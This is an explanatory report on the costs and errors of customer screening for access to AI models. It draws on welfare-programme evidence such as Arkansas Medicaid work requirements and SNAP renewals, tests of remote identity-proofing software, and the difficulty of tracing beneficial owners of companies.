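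Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with the same credentials, skill at improving an application is unrelated to merit. That may be too optimistic for customer checks, since an organised evader has probably had more practice at answering the questions than a first-time customer. Their preferred design admits applicants with strong credentials directly and lets some of the others qualify by submitting optional written material.

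### Why honest users pay different prices

The c in the first inequality also varies among legitimate users, often for reasons unrelated to risk. A well-paid consultant may lose more money than a student from an hour of paperwork, but the consultant probably has a passport and perhaps an assistant. The student may have to pay for a passport and wait for it.

Who gives up depends on the kind of burden. *Equitable screening* (2024) models payments as a heavier burden on poorer people and waiting as a heavier burden on richer people. A verification fee would therefore drive away different customers than a long queue would, even if the average customer minded both equally.

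Time can be a burden on poor people too. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian study, points out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost wages but may hurt a poor person more. Similarly, if richer applicants take a bus and poorer ones walk, each extra kilometre can be a greater burden for the walkers. In the Indonesian data, however, neither effect explained why people did or did not apply, so a provider should check for these effects rather than assume them.

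Some people cannot meet a requirement at all, however much they value access. *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (2023) models school admissions in which some able students cannot put in enough effort to reach a high test score, so their low scores do not reflect their ability. Similarly, a small company with one overworked founder can fail a documentation requirement that a larger company with a worse reason for wanting access has the staff to meet.

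People also have limited attention. The user bears c today, while much of v arrives later, so a distracted person may put off the form until the deadline has passed, as often happens in US welfare programmes. The inequality implies that access was not worth the trouble to this user, which is sometimes true, but some users who miss the deadline would have been glad to have finished.

A provider that does not know how these burdens fall on different applicants has reason to be careful about imposing them. *Prices vs. Quantities (2026)* considers a regulator who knows the average burden of waiting in line but not how it relates to people's willingness to wait. The regulator guards best against the worst case by handing out the good at random, with no queue. A provider cannot do the same, because some of its applicants may do serious harm with what they get, a possibility the paper's model leaves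 out. But the reasoning applies to any burden a provider adds only in the hope that it will deter the wrong people.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a provider introduces an identity check for a million legitimate users and 1,000 evaders, of whom 800 are casual and 200 are organised. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example of a check with a 2% error rate, but here the evaders are divided into two kinds.

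| Group | Before the check | Stopped or gave up | Still have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 950,000 |
| Casual evaders | 800 | 720 (90%) | 80 |
| Organised evaders | 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 |

The check stops 740 evaders but loses the provider 50,000 legitimate users, or about 68 for each evader stopped. If the provider introduced it mainly because of the organised evaders, it loses 2,500 legitimate users for each of those it stops. This second figure attributes the whole loss to stopping organised evaders, so it is fair only if stopping the casual ones has little value, for example because the model's refusals already deal with them.

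The check would cut the number of evaders by 74%, but it would raise the organised share of evaders from 20% to 69%. If each organised evader runs 100 accounts and each casual evader runs one, the number of accounts run by evaders would fall by only 13%, from 20,800 to 18,080.

The check also takes time from the users who pass it. If each of these 950,000 users spends five minutes on it, they spend about 79,000 hours in total.

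#### Which assumptions matter

The result depends most on the share of legitimate users who give up. If it were 0.1% instead of 5%, 1,000 of them would give up, or about 1.4 for each evader stopped and 50 for each organised evader stopped. Neither percentage is an estimate of any real provider's rate.

Better detection has a limited effect because there are only 200 organised evaders to catch. Even if the check stopped 90% of them instead of 10%, it would still lose about 278 legitimate users for each one it stopped. If there were a hundred times as many evaders of both kinds, the check would stop more evaders than it lost legitimate users.

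Comparing the number of legitimate users lost with the number of evaders stopped treats the two as equally important, which they rarely are. Suppose each legitimate user who loses access is $100 worse off, a total of $5 million, and ignore the time spent by users who pass the check. If casual evaders do no damage, the check prevents more harm than it causes only if the organised evaders it stops would each have done more than $250,000 of harm on average. A group planning a serious cyberattack could easily do that much, but someone reselling cheap access to a chatbot probably could not.

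The first inequality gives a reason to think $100 may be too high. People who give up because v is less than c lose only v, so if the check is $20 worth of trouble to them, they lose less than $20. This argument is good for a check that takes a few minutes, but much weaker for a user whose c is high because they need a new passport, since that person may lose something valuable.

A higher m could overturn the result, because organised evaders would have to pay again for every account. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* uses this point to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

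Many requirements that raise m also raise c. Requiring a live selfie for each new account burdens an evader every time, but it also burdens a legitimate user once. Better requirements mainly affect second and later accounts. OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing an ID places no burden on most customers, but somebody who wants 100 verified organisations quickly has to find 100 people with suitable documents.

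The other possibility is to reduce W. An account that the provider closes after two days is worth less to an evader than one that lasts a year, and closing evaders' accounts quickly doesn't burden legitimate users unless the provider closes one of theirs by mistake.

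## What welfare programs show about forms and renewals

The invented example in the last section assumed that an identity check would lose 5% of its legitimate users, and most of the result depended on that guess. For US welfare programmes, researchers have measured who drops out when people must prove that they qualify, sometimes every month. Many who drop out do qualify, and in some programmes they are as needy as those who stay, or needier.

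### Arkansas asked for a report every month

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, under federal rules. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to put a Medicaid work requirement into practice. People aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month working or doing another accepted activity, such as job training or community service, unless they were exempt, for example because of pregnancy or disability.

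They also had to go online every month to report their hours or their exemption. Anyone who fell short of the required hours or failed to report for three months within a year lost coverage, as *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* explains. A cashier who worked the same shifts all year had to report the same hours twelve times.

By early 2019 the state had removed about 18,000 adults, most of whom had never submitted a report. That was one in four of the people subject to the rule, according to *Pain But No Gain* by CBPP, a think tank critical of the rule. A federal judge halted the requirement in April 2019.

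Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, reported on the first year, and Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, added a second. They telephoned 8,661 low-income adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas in 2016, 2018 and 2019. They compared changes among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with changes among younger and older Arkansans, whom the rule did not cover. They then made the same comparison in the other three states, so that a change affecting all Arkansans, or everyone in their thirties and forties, would not count as an effect of the rule.

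In 2018, coverage through Medicaid, or through the private plans Arkansas bought with Medicaid money, fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to those comparison groups. The share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points. Employment did not change significantly. KFF Health News reported that the raw employment rate among the Arkansans concerned fell from about 42% to just below 39%, although the state wanted it to rise.

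More than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, yet about one in four lost coverage. Out of every 100 people subject to the rule, then, about 25 lost coverage and at most 5 had failed to meet it. Even if all 5 were among the 25, about four out of five of those who lost coverage should have kept it. This estimate is rough because it combines a count of removals with a telephone survey, but the survey would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that most of them should have kept their coverage.

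Confusion seems to explain much of the loss. According to AJMC's *Study Finds No Change in Employment After Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, only half were reporting online as the state required, mainly because others found the process confusing or lacked internet access. In late 2019, months after the judge's order, more than 70% of Arkansans surveyed were unsure whether the policy was in effect.

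The survey's main weakness is that only about 15% of the people contacted responded. The researchers weighted the answers to match the low-income population, but had no state enrolment records to link them to. A later paper, *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), used national survey data instead and linked the rule to a 4.4-point rise in the share of people aged 30 to 49 without insurance. This is smaller than the first survey's 7.1-point rise, and employment again showed no significant change.

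It is less clear how many people got their coverage back. Sommers and colleagues conclude that most of the losses reversed after the court order, because by late 2019 coverage no longer differed significantly from that in the comparison groups. But the raw share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with coverage fell from 70.5% before the rule to 63.7% during it, then rose only to 66.1% afterwards. CBPP reports that very few of the 18,000 regained coverage in the following year. Both accounts could be right, since new people can enrol while those the state removed stay out.

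Officials defended the policy by arguing that people needed more time to find work and that many would get private insurance later. The second survey followed them for eighteen months and found no gain in employment. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank more sympathetic to such rules, argues that the rules refocus Medicaid on the most vulnerable patients. This is the hopeful theory of screening from the previous section, which only works if a good number of people in the programme should not be there, and Arkansas had few such people.

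### A closed office and a late interview

Arkansas added a new duty. In two other studies the rules stayed as they were, and only the practical difficulty of following them changed.

The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, has local offices where staff help people apply. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened in the surrounding areas when the agency closed some of these offices. Their 2017 summary lists the records they used, including closing dates, waiting times, call volumes and applicants' characteristics, such as zip codes.

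After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, and the decline persisted. If the closings had discouraged a typical mix of applicants, both figures would have fallen by about the same percentage. If the whole loss came from people who no longer applied, those people were about 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to win approval (16 divided by 10). Some of the loss may instead have come from people who applied without help and made mistakes in the paperwork. In either case, the check wrongly excluded people.

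The effect was largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices, which took on the extra applicants, mattered more than longer journeys. The agency chose which offices to close, so areas with closings may have differed from others in ways the records do not capture.

The second study concerns food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Households must periodically prove again that they qualify, and this renewal includes an interview. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared households given interview dates early in the month with those given late ones. A late date leaves less time to reschedule a missed interview. If renewal removed only people who no longer qualified, the interview date would not affect whether a household stayed on SNAP.

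Later dates cut the rate of successful renewal by 22%. Most of the households that failed for this reason soon came back, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. The households lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year according to the working version of the paper, or $550 according to Digital Government Hub's *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025). A minority of them accounted for much of the loss.

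The people who dropped out because of a late date were as needy as the average participant, so the shorter deadline did not screen out those who needed help less. The agency then had to process a new application from each person who came back. The summary also reports that younger adults, people with jobs and households with children are more likely to drop out and return. This may be because they have little spare time.

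Homonoff and Somerville measured the effect of the interview date, not how many people lose benefits over the whole renewal process or how many of those people no longer qualified. They studied California, which has one of the lowest rates of SNAP take-up in the country. Homonoff suggested two remedies to the American Economic Association. The state could keep paying benefits for one more month after a missed renewal, or give everyone thirty days after the interview to finish the paperwork.

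### Help that brought in people with less need

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment in Pennsylvania with 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for SNAP but were not enrolled. They were randomly divided into three groups. The first was not contacted, the second was told they probably qualified, and the third was told the same and offered help with the application.

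| Group | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| No contact | 6% |
| Information only | 11% |
| Information and help | 18% |

Telling people they probably qualified nearly doubled enrolment, and also helping them with the form raised it further, by more than the information alone had. Both a lack of information and the difficulty of applying were keeping people out. But the people who enrolled in response were less sick and received lower benefits than the average person who enrolled without any contact, so reducing the burden had brought in people who needed the programme less.

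This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory of ordeals, under which the paperwork would have been screening out some people who needed the benefit less. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo instead think the obstacles that stop people from acting in their own interest may be greater for needier people, so the neediest stay away even when offered help. Even in the group given the most help, 82% had not enrolled after nine months.

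The office closings had a different result, with the people who dropped out more likely than average to qualify, but the two studies changed different things for different people. A closing takes help away from people who are already trying to apply, while the Pennsylvania researchers wrote to people who were not. The experiment also covered only elderly people in one state, and it measured need among people who probably all qualified. It gives no reason to think that easier forms let in people who should be kept out, which is what a cloud provider or AI company would want to know.

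### The national rule, and the first figures from Nebraska

In 2025 Congress passed a national Medicaid work requirement, which applies in most states from 1 January 2027. It covers certain recipients aged 19 to 64, mainly the low-income adults whom most states added when they expanded the programme, a group of nearly 20 million people. They must do 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month, which equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14 and people too ill to work are exempt. Renewals will come twice a year instead of once.

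Supporters of Medicaid work requirements expect them to move people out of poverty and save the federal government money. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) puts the savings at $325 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects the requirements to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that figure and describes a cancer patient who was told he had lost his coverage.

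Part of that loss is deliberate. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper on how the Budget Office makes its projections, distinguishes people the rule makes ineligible from eligible people whom its paperwork stops from enrolling. A fall in total enrolment doesn't show how many people are in each group. SNAP participation, for instance, fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, after the same law widened its work requirement. It fell by about half in Arizona, where state officials blamed their own difficulty implementing the changes. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) notes that the Budget Office and others had expected a fall, though a slower one.

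Nebraska chose to start its Medicaid work reporting requirement early, on 1 May 2026 for new applicants and 1 July for people already enrolled. The state's Medicaid director told Tradeoffs he saw it as a way to help members towards economic stability. *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, gives the first results. The centre's director, a critic of the policy, wrote it using figures the state published.

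At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had failed to supply information the state asked for, as had 84% of the applicants whose reason for refusal was clear. The state listed another 4,434 applicants as unable to enrol for "any other reason", which it did not explain. If a quarter of those were also paperwork failures, the total would double.

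Some people who failed to send information may not have qualified, since a person who has stopped working may not bother to reply. But Nebraska also applied the rule leniently, by accepting people's own declarations. In May, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) called this approach generous and predicted that it would limit the early harm. States that demand documents from the start may well see more people lose coverage.

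#### Using records the state already has

Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the requirement through work or another activity, and 97% of them met it by earning at least $580 a month. A state can often check that in its own wage data without sending anyone a form, but the centre could not tell how many of the 2,449 were renewed that way. In September 2025, before the rule, Nebraska made 88% of its successful Medicaid renewals from existing data, although KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* gives an average of 69% for the six months before that.

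Nebraska also excused people automatically, based on addresses it already had. After a plant closed in Dawson County, the state exempted everyone who had lived there since February, and it made similar exceptions for counties hit by wildfires and storms.

Checking records works less well for people whose reason for an exemption is not in a database. A carer has no payslip for looking after a relative, and someone too frail to work may be unable to afford a doctor to certify it. Federal rules let states accept self-declaration for the first year, but at least six states want documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Earlier in the year, 29 of the 43 states subject to the rule had planned to accept self-declaration and 5 had ruled it out.

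Better forms help only up to a point. Michigan redesigned its notices and reporting system around the people who would use them before its short-lived work requirement, and *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements* reports that the trained helpers who assisted enrollees liked the materials. The helpers still found the policy hard to navigate, and enrollees had trouble with internet access, telephones and transport. The helpers feared that many enrollees would lose coverage for failing to report, but a court stopped the requirement before anyone did, so that prediction was not tested.

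The federal government seems to have accepted part of this argument. On 13 November the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the programme, let states delay penalties until the end of June 2027. States that delay must still assess who meets the requirement, but will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. The agency also urged every state to search its own data before asking for paperwork. The official in charge said that if the data show a person works, that person "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

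States have until 11 December to decide whether to take the extra time. About a dozen have said they will, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December without it. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes altogether. States that take the extra time could use it to count how many people they would have removed and find out how many of those qualified. Arkansas learned the second number only from outside researchers.

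### What carries over to AI access

The finding most relevant to AI companies and cloud providers is that losses can add up when a check is repeated. Suppose a check loses 5% of legitimate users each time, the same invented rate as in the last section. If a provider repeats it every month, and each month's losses are independent and permanent, only about 54% of those users (0.95 to the twelfth power) are left after a year, even though the check has not become stricter.

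A provider that closed an account only after three missed months in a year, the rule Arkansas used, would lose far fewer users, about 2 in every 100 at the same 5% chance of missing each month. Yet Arkansas removed about a quarter of the people subject to its rule. The allowance protects people who forget a month, but most of those Arkansas removed had never reported at all. A provider could lose customers in the same way if it announced a new attestation, a signed statement about what the customer is doing, in an email that half of them never opened.

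Existing records could replace some of these requests. A cloud provider already knows how long a customer has been paying and whether its use has changed, and it can look up a registered company's details instead of asking for them again. As in Nebraska, this will favour customers with the right records, such as firms in a public register, over those who are harder to confirm, such as researchers between university posts.

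Short deadlines are the easiest thing to test. A provider could randomly give some customers ten days to re-verify and others thirty, then compare the past activity of those who missed the deadline. If the ten-day group lost more customers but no more with suspicious records, the shorter deadline would only be losing people, as the late interviews did in California.

Other parts of the welfare evidence apply poorly to AI providers. The studies contain a lot of evidence about people who qualify and very little about organised evaders, although benefit agencies do face such evaders, who often use stolen identities. Arkansas wanted to exclude people who did not work, whereas a provider wants to exclude people who may hire somebody to complete its forms and are unlikely to miss a deadline out of confusion. Repeated paperwork could therefore drive away honest users while the evaders stay. The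 shares of people lost in Arkansas or California also do not predict the share of users an AI company would lose.

Many cloud customers are firms. A company that rents enough chips to fall under the November 2026 rule very probably employs someone who deals with regulators and can take on a quarterly form. It also has a contract and an account manager to call if something goes wrong. The crowded offices that Deshpande and Li studied may be the closer parallel for such a firm, because a slow review by an overstretched provider would delay it regardless of its staff.

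Students and independent researchers are much more like the Medicaid recipient. They do the paperwork themselves, in their own time, and may have no office address or employer to vouch for them. Losing access to a model is a far smaller harm than losing health insurance, and they may be able to switch to another company's model. But this also gives them less reason to persist, so a burden that a sick person would put up with to get treatment could make a student give up.

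## Proving who a person is

A student who goes through with an identity check will probably never deal with a member of staff. The US standards agency NIST calls the usual arrangement "remote unattended identity proofing". Its *Identity Proofing Overview* defines this as a process that software runs from start to finish, in a place and on a device that the provider does not control.

The software has to establish that a document is genuine and that the person holding the phone is the document's owner. A full check takes six steps, though some services skip one. The user photographs the document, and the software tests whether it is authentic. The software then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and looks up the details in a database. The service then accepts or refuses the user.

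Honest users and fraudsters must both pass every step of an identity check, so an honest user can be rejected at any of them. A fraudster with someone else's genuine ID card is unlikely to be caught by the card or database checks.

### From the photo to the decision

Much of the public evidence on individual steps in identity checks comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested commercial systems under anonymous labels in two rounds, the second in 2025.

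Problems start with the photograph of the ID. In the first round of testing, 55% of the errors in matching people to their IDs arose while software extracted information from the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Performance also varied with the phone and the state that issued the ID.

A photograph also doesn't show some of the features that make a card hard to forge. An older guide, NIST's *IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing*, warns that a provider may be unable to check microprinting or the card's texture remotely, although holograms and colour-changing ink may show up on live video.

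The authenticity test is the weakest step. In 2025 the department tested seven systems on genuine IDs from Maryland and California and on fakes from a government forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met the minimum standards for both types of error, refusing genuine cards and accepting fakes. Another refused 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third refused more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine card. An AI company that takes documents from most countries needs software that can recognise far more designs than those of two states.

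Software is much better at matching the selfie to the portrait. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met every minimum standard in 2025, though three failed to match more than half of genuine users. On the median system, impostors who resembled the card's owner in characteristics such as age and sex produced 11 times as many false matches as random strangers. The absolute risk can still be small. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 0.02%.

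NIST also found in 2019 that most face-matching algorithms had different error rates for different groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that algorithms fail to match genuine users mostly because of poor photographs, for example when there is too little light for dark skin or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. It adds that false matches occur even with excellent photographs, and that one possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a particular group.

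The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, which implies a rate of 0.01% for white men. A false match admits an impostor, so with this algorithm a Black woman whose card has been stolen has less protection than a white man in the same position. The trade group points out that all these rates are low.

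The next test checks for a live person. "Active" systems require the user to do something for the camera, while "passive" ones only analyse the image. The table shows how many systems met the department's minimum standards in 2025. The figures for live-person tests come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Test | Systems tested | Accepted enough genuine users or cards | Stopped enough fakes |
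|---|---|---|---|
| Document is genuine | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Live person, active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Live person, passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

One active system stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users. In the first round, active systems wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. The best passive system in 2025 refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and missed 1.7% of attacks, so a provider that chooses its supplier carefully can keep both error rates low.

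The service may then compare the applicant's details with official records or shared data. According to the US Department of Labor, states send unemployment insurance claims to a central hub, which compares them with several datasets and flags suspicious ones. Such checks can expose an invented person, but they are much less useful against identity theft because a stolen name and date of birth match the records. The details of an honest person who has just married and changed their name may also not match.

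#### Errors across the whole check

Small errors add up when an identity check has several steps. If three steps each refuse 5% of genuine users, and the failures are independent, about 14% fail at least one (1 − 0.95³).

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US General Services Administration to test the whole process. They asked 3,991 people to photograph their ID and their face on their own phones for each of five commercial services. The best service wrongly refused 10.5%, three others between 14% and 16%, and the fifth 53.1%.

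One of the five refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones significantly more often than its average user. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The researchers found no significant differences in the other three, but the margins of error were wide, partly because only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones.

The participants never learned whether they had passed, so they could not try again, as a real customer usually can. If half of those who had failed passed on each retry, the best service would refuse 2.6% after three attempts. However, the researchers left out people who quit the study partway, who may have found the technology hardest. They also didn't measure how many fraudsters got through. Fatima and colleagues add that the alternatives have drawbacks too, since going to an office is less convenient and checking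 only personal details is easier to cheat.

### Honest people without the right document

These tests all work only if the applicant owns a suitable document. In July 2006 the United States began requiring people applying for or renewing Medicaid to document their citizenship. Until then, most states had let them declare it in writing under penalty of perjury. A passport was enough by itself, but a driving licence proved only identity, so its holder also needed a birth certificate or similar evidence.

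Federal officials estimated that the average person would need ten minutes to find and hand over the documents. But the state had to see originals or certified copies, and people who used to apply by post did not want to mail away their driving licences. One state said a birth certificate from another state could take six months or more to arrive. Existing members kept their coverage while they looked for documents, but new applicants had to wait for coverage.

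The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state Medicaid offices about the rule's first months. In *Medicaid* (2007), 22 of 44 states reported that the rule had reduced enrolment, 12 saw no effect and 10 did not know. Most of the 22 attributed the fall to delays or losses of coverage for people who seemed to be eligible citizens. One state that kept count had refused or removed more than 18,000 people over seven months for lack of documents, including an average of 15.6% of each month's applicants, and generally believed they were citizens.

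GAO did not verify these reports from the states. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Medicaid documentation requirement disproportionately harms non-Hispanics* also attributed the fall almost entirely to citizens' difficulty getting documents quickly.

Sommers (2010), in *Targeting in Medicaid*, used national survey data and reached a different conclusion. He found that the rule had no significant effect on citizens but each year screened out 390,000 non-citizen adults, a quarter of those in the programme, and 81,000 non-citizen children. Both accounts may be partly right. Many states reported delays, which a national survey can miss, and 18,000 people are a small share of the nearly 40 million members the rule covered. Some non-citizens qualify for Medicaid, so a fall in their numbers doesn't prove that everyone who left was ineligible.

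Sommers judges that the rule screened out the right people but estimates that it still caused a net loss to society of $600 million, because states spent more on administration and citizens bore the burden of proving their status. This result is consistent with Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory.

#### People with no official identification

The World Bank's latest estimate, republished by eTrade for all, is that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. The Bank bases this count mainly on survey answers for adults and birth registration for children. Many of those without proof are children, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, and women are disproportionately affected, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026).

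In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults now have ID. Those without it are concentrated in Africa. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* lists eight countries where fewer than 70% of adults have ID, among them Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda. The most common obstacles are the cost of getting ID and the travel required. Many people without ID probably also lack a good internet connection, so an ID rule may not be the only thing keeping them from a frontier model. But a programmer in Kampala with a laptop and no ID card would fail the first step of Anthropic's check.

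### Real identities in the wrong hands

US unemployment offices had built their systems to catch claimants who lied or made mistakes about their own cases, according to U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity*. When Congress greatly expanded benefits in 2020, criminal groups began filing claims in other people's names. Everything in such a claim could be true of the person it named.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that unemployment fraud of all kinds totaled $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out. GAO sampled payments and then used a statistical model to produce the estimate. The Labor Department objected that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" (Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023), but did not dispute that fraud was rampant early on. By May 2023 the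 states had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of the estimate.

A comparison with prison records would have exposed some of the false claims. The department's inspector general found that roughly $100 million had gone to people already in jail, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

Many states turned to ID.me, a private company that verifies identities online. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) says some states received hundreds of applications a day that obviously came from bots, and officials asked whether a bot was entitled to a formal decision it could appeal. It also reports that nine states made people pass an identity check before they could apply for unemployment benefits. An honest person who failed the check had no claim on file and few other ways to get the benefits.

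#### Did the new checks work?

Nobody seems to have measured properly how much fraud the checks stopped or how many honest claimants they kept out. New York adopted ID.me in early 2021, and the state comptroller later found that the labour department had failed to track critical measures of its performance. New York Focus' *New York's Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment* reports complaints from honest claimants, one of them "pretty much penniless", but complaints do not show how many people got stuck.

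The company's supporters pointed out that the number of successful applicants fell once it took over. Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud* rightly disputes that this proves anything about fraud. The number alone doesn't show who gave up. The federal emergency benefits also expired in September 2021, so thieves had much less to gain. To separate these effects, a state would have had to take a random sample of the people who failed and find out who they were.

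States made identity checks for unemployment insurance somewhat more flexible. By 2024, 20 agencies appeared to let claimants choose how to prove their identity, according to Digital Government Hub's *Account Creation and Identity Proofing in Online UI Applications* (2024).

### Documents and faces made with AI

The pandemic thieves mostly needed other people's data, but generative AI can also supply a matching document or face. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* warns that anyone with a smartphone can now produce convincing fake video or images within minutes, a task that until recently took considerable expertise. Police in one country told FATF about criminals who combined details from stolen documents with their own and used the resulting identities to open bank accounts and get past face recognition.

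FinCEN has also warned American banks about accounts that criminals opened with AI-made identity documents. Banks noticed most of these accounts when they rechecked the documents used to open them, according to The Paypers' *FinCEN warns financial institutions of deepfake media fraud schemes*. Rechecking therefore helps, but a provider can do it only if it or its supplier has kept the images, and wary customers would rather they weren't kept.

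Neither body says how common such fakes are, and both describe only cases that someone detected. The Homeland Security tests suggest that the best software stops most attempts, at least of the kinds the department tried. The bigger change may be that AI lowers m, the cost of each further account in the earlier inequality. Providers can respond with stricter live-person tests, but these may reject more honest users, particularly older ones.

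### What a passport and a selfie tell an AI company

Anthropic's check has the same components as the services Fatima and colleagues tested. The study did not name those services, so outsiders can't tell whether Persona, Anthropic's supplier, was among them. If an AI company did as well as the best of them and its users could retry as in the example above, about 26,000 honest people would still be refused in a million requests for ID. Some would get through with help from staff, and others would give up.

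An organised group can use stolen identities, or find a real person who will pass the identity check under their own name and then let others use the account. Even flawless software would accept that person, because all their answers are true.

A verified identity is most useful when the company can check it against records such as a sanctions list or its own list of banned users. It also gives the police a name if something goes wrong, which may deter people who signed up under their own name. But the company learns very little about intent from it. Someone planning their first cyberattack and a student writing a thesis on computer security can both show a valid passport, and neither appears on any list.

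#### Why nationality is harder to establish

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time.

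Even if Anthropic had already held an ID for every user, it could not have determined whether many of them counted as foreign. It accepts driving licences, and a foreigner living in Texas can have a Texas licence. This is why the Medicaid rule treated a licence as proof of identity but not of citizenship. A passport shows nationality, but it cannot show that its holder has no second one. US export rules also exclude permanent residents from the term "foreign person", so a French citizen with a green card could have been entitled to access that a French passport would seem to rule out. If the customer is a company, the person who passed the check may have dozens of colleagues who use the same account.

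Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, according to a letter described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A ban on all foreigners is broader than that concern, since it covers a Canadian nurse and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, yet it misses an American whom one of those services has recruited. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after first authorising release to specific trusted partners.

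## Finding who stands behind a company

When a company signs up as a customer, the person who fills in the form and shows a passport may be an employee, a lawyer or someone whose only job is to sign. The provider still has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Researchers have tested how often firms ask who that is by writing to thousands of them on behalf of fictitious customers.

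### Where the trail breaks

A provider begins with the customer's registration papers, which usually name its directors and sometimes its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the provider needs that company's papers too, and so on until it reaches a person. Suppose a customer in Singapore is owned by a company in Delaware, which is owned by a company in the Seychelles with a hired director. The provider then needs accurate records from all three places, and a gap in any of them ends the search.

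The companies in such a chain are often shells. A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, sign contracts and own property. Anyone can set one up within hours or days, and it costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies serve legal purposes, such as holding shares in other firms, but they become dangerous when nobody can link them to the person in control.

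*Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, considers three ways to link a company to its real owner. Police can investigate, but their powers stop at the border, and the company, its owner and the firm that formed it may be in different countries. A government register can record owners, but in 2012 the researchers knew of only one, in Jersey, that held the beneficial owner's name. The third way is to require corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies, to collect and keep proof of the owner's identity. The researchers think only this one works in practice, because police can't recover a name that the provider never asked for. As one provider told them, "no information is taken, so none can be given".

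### The experiment with invented customers

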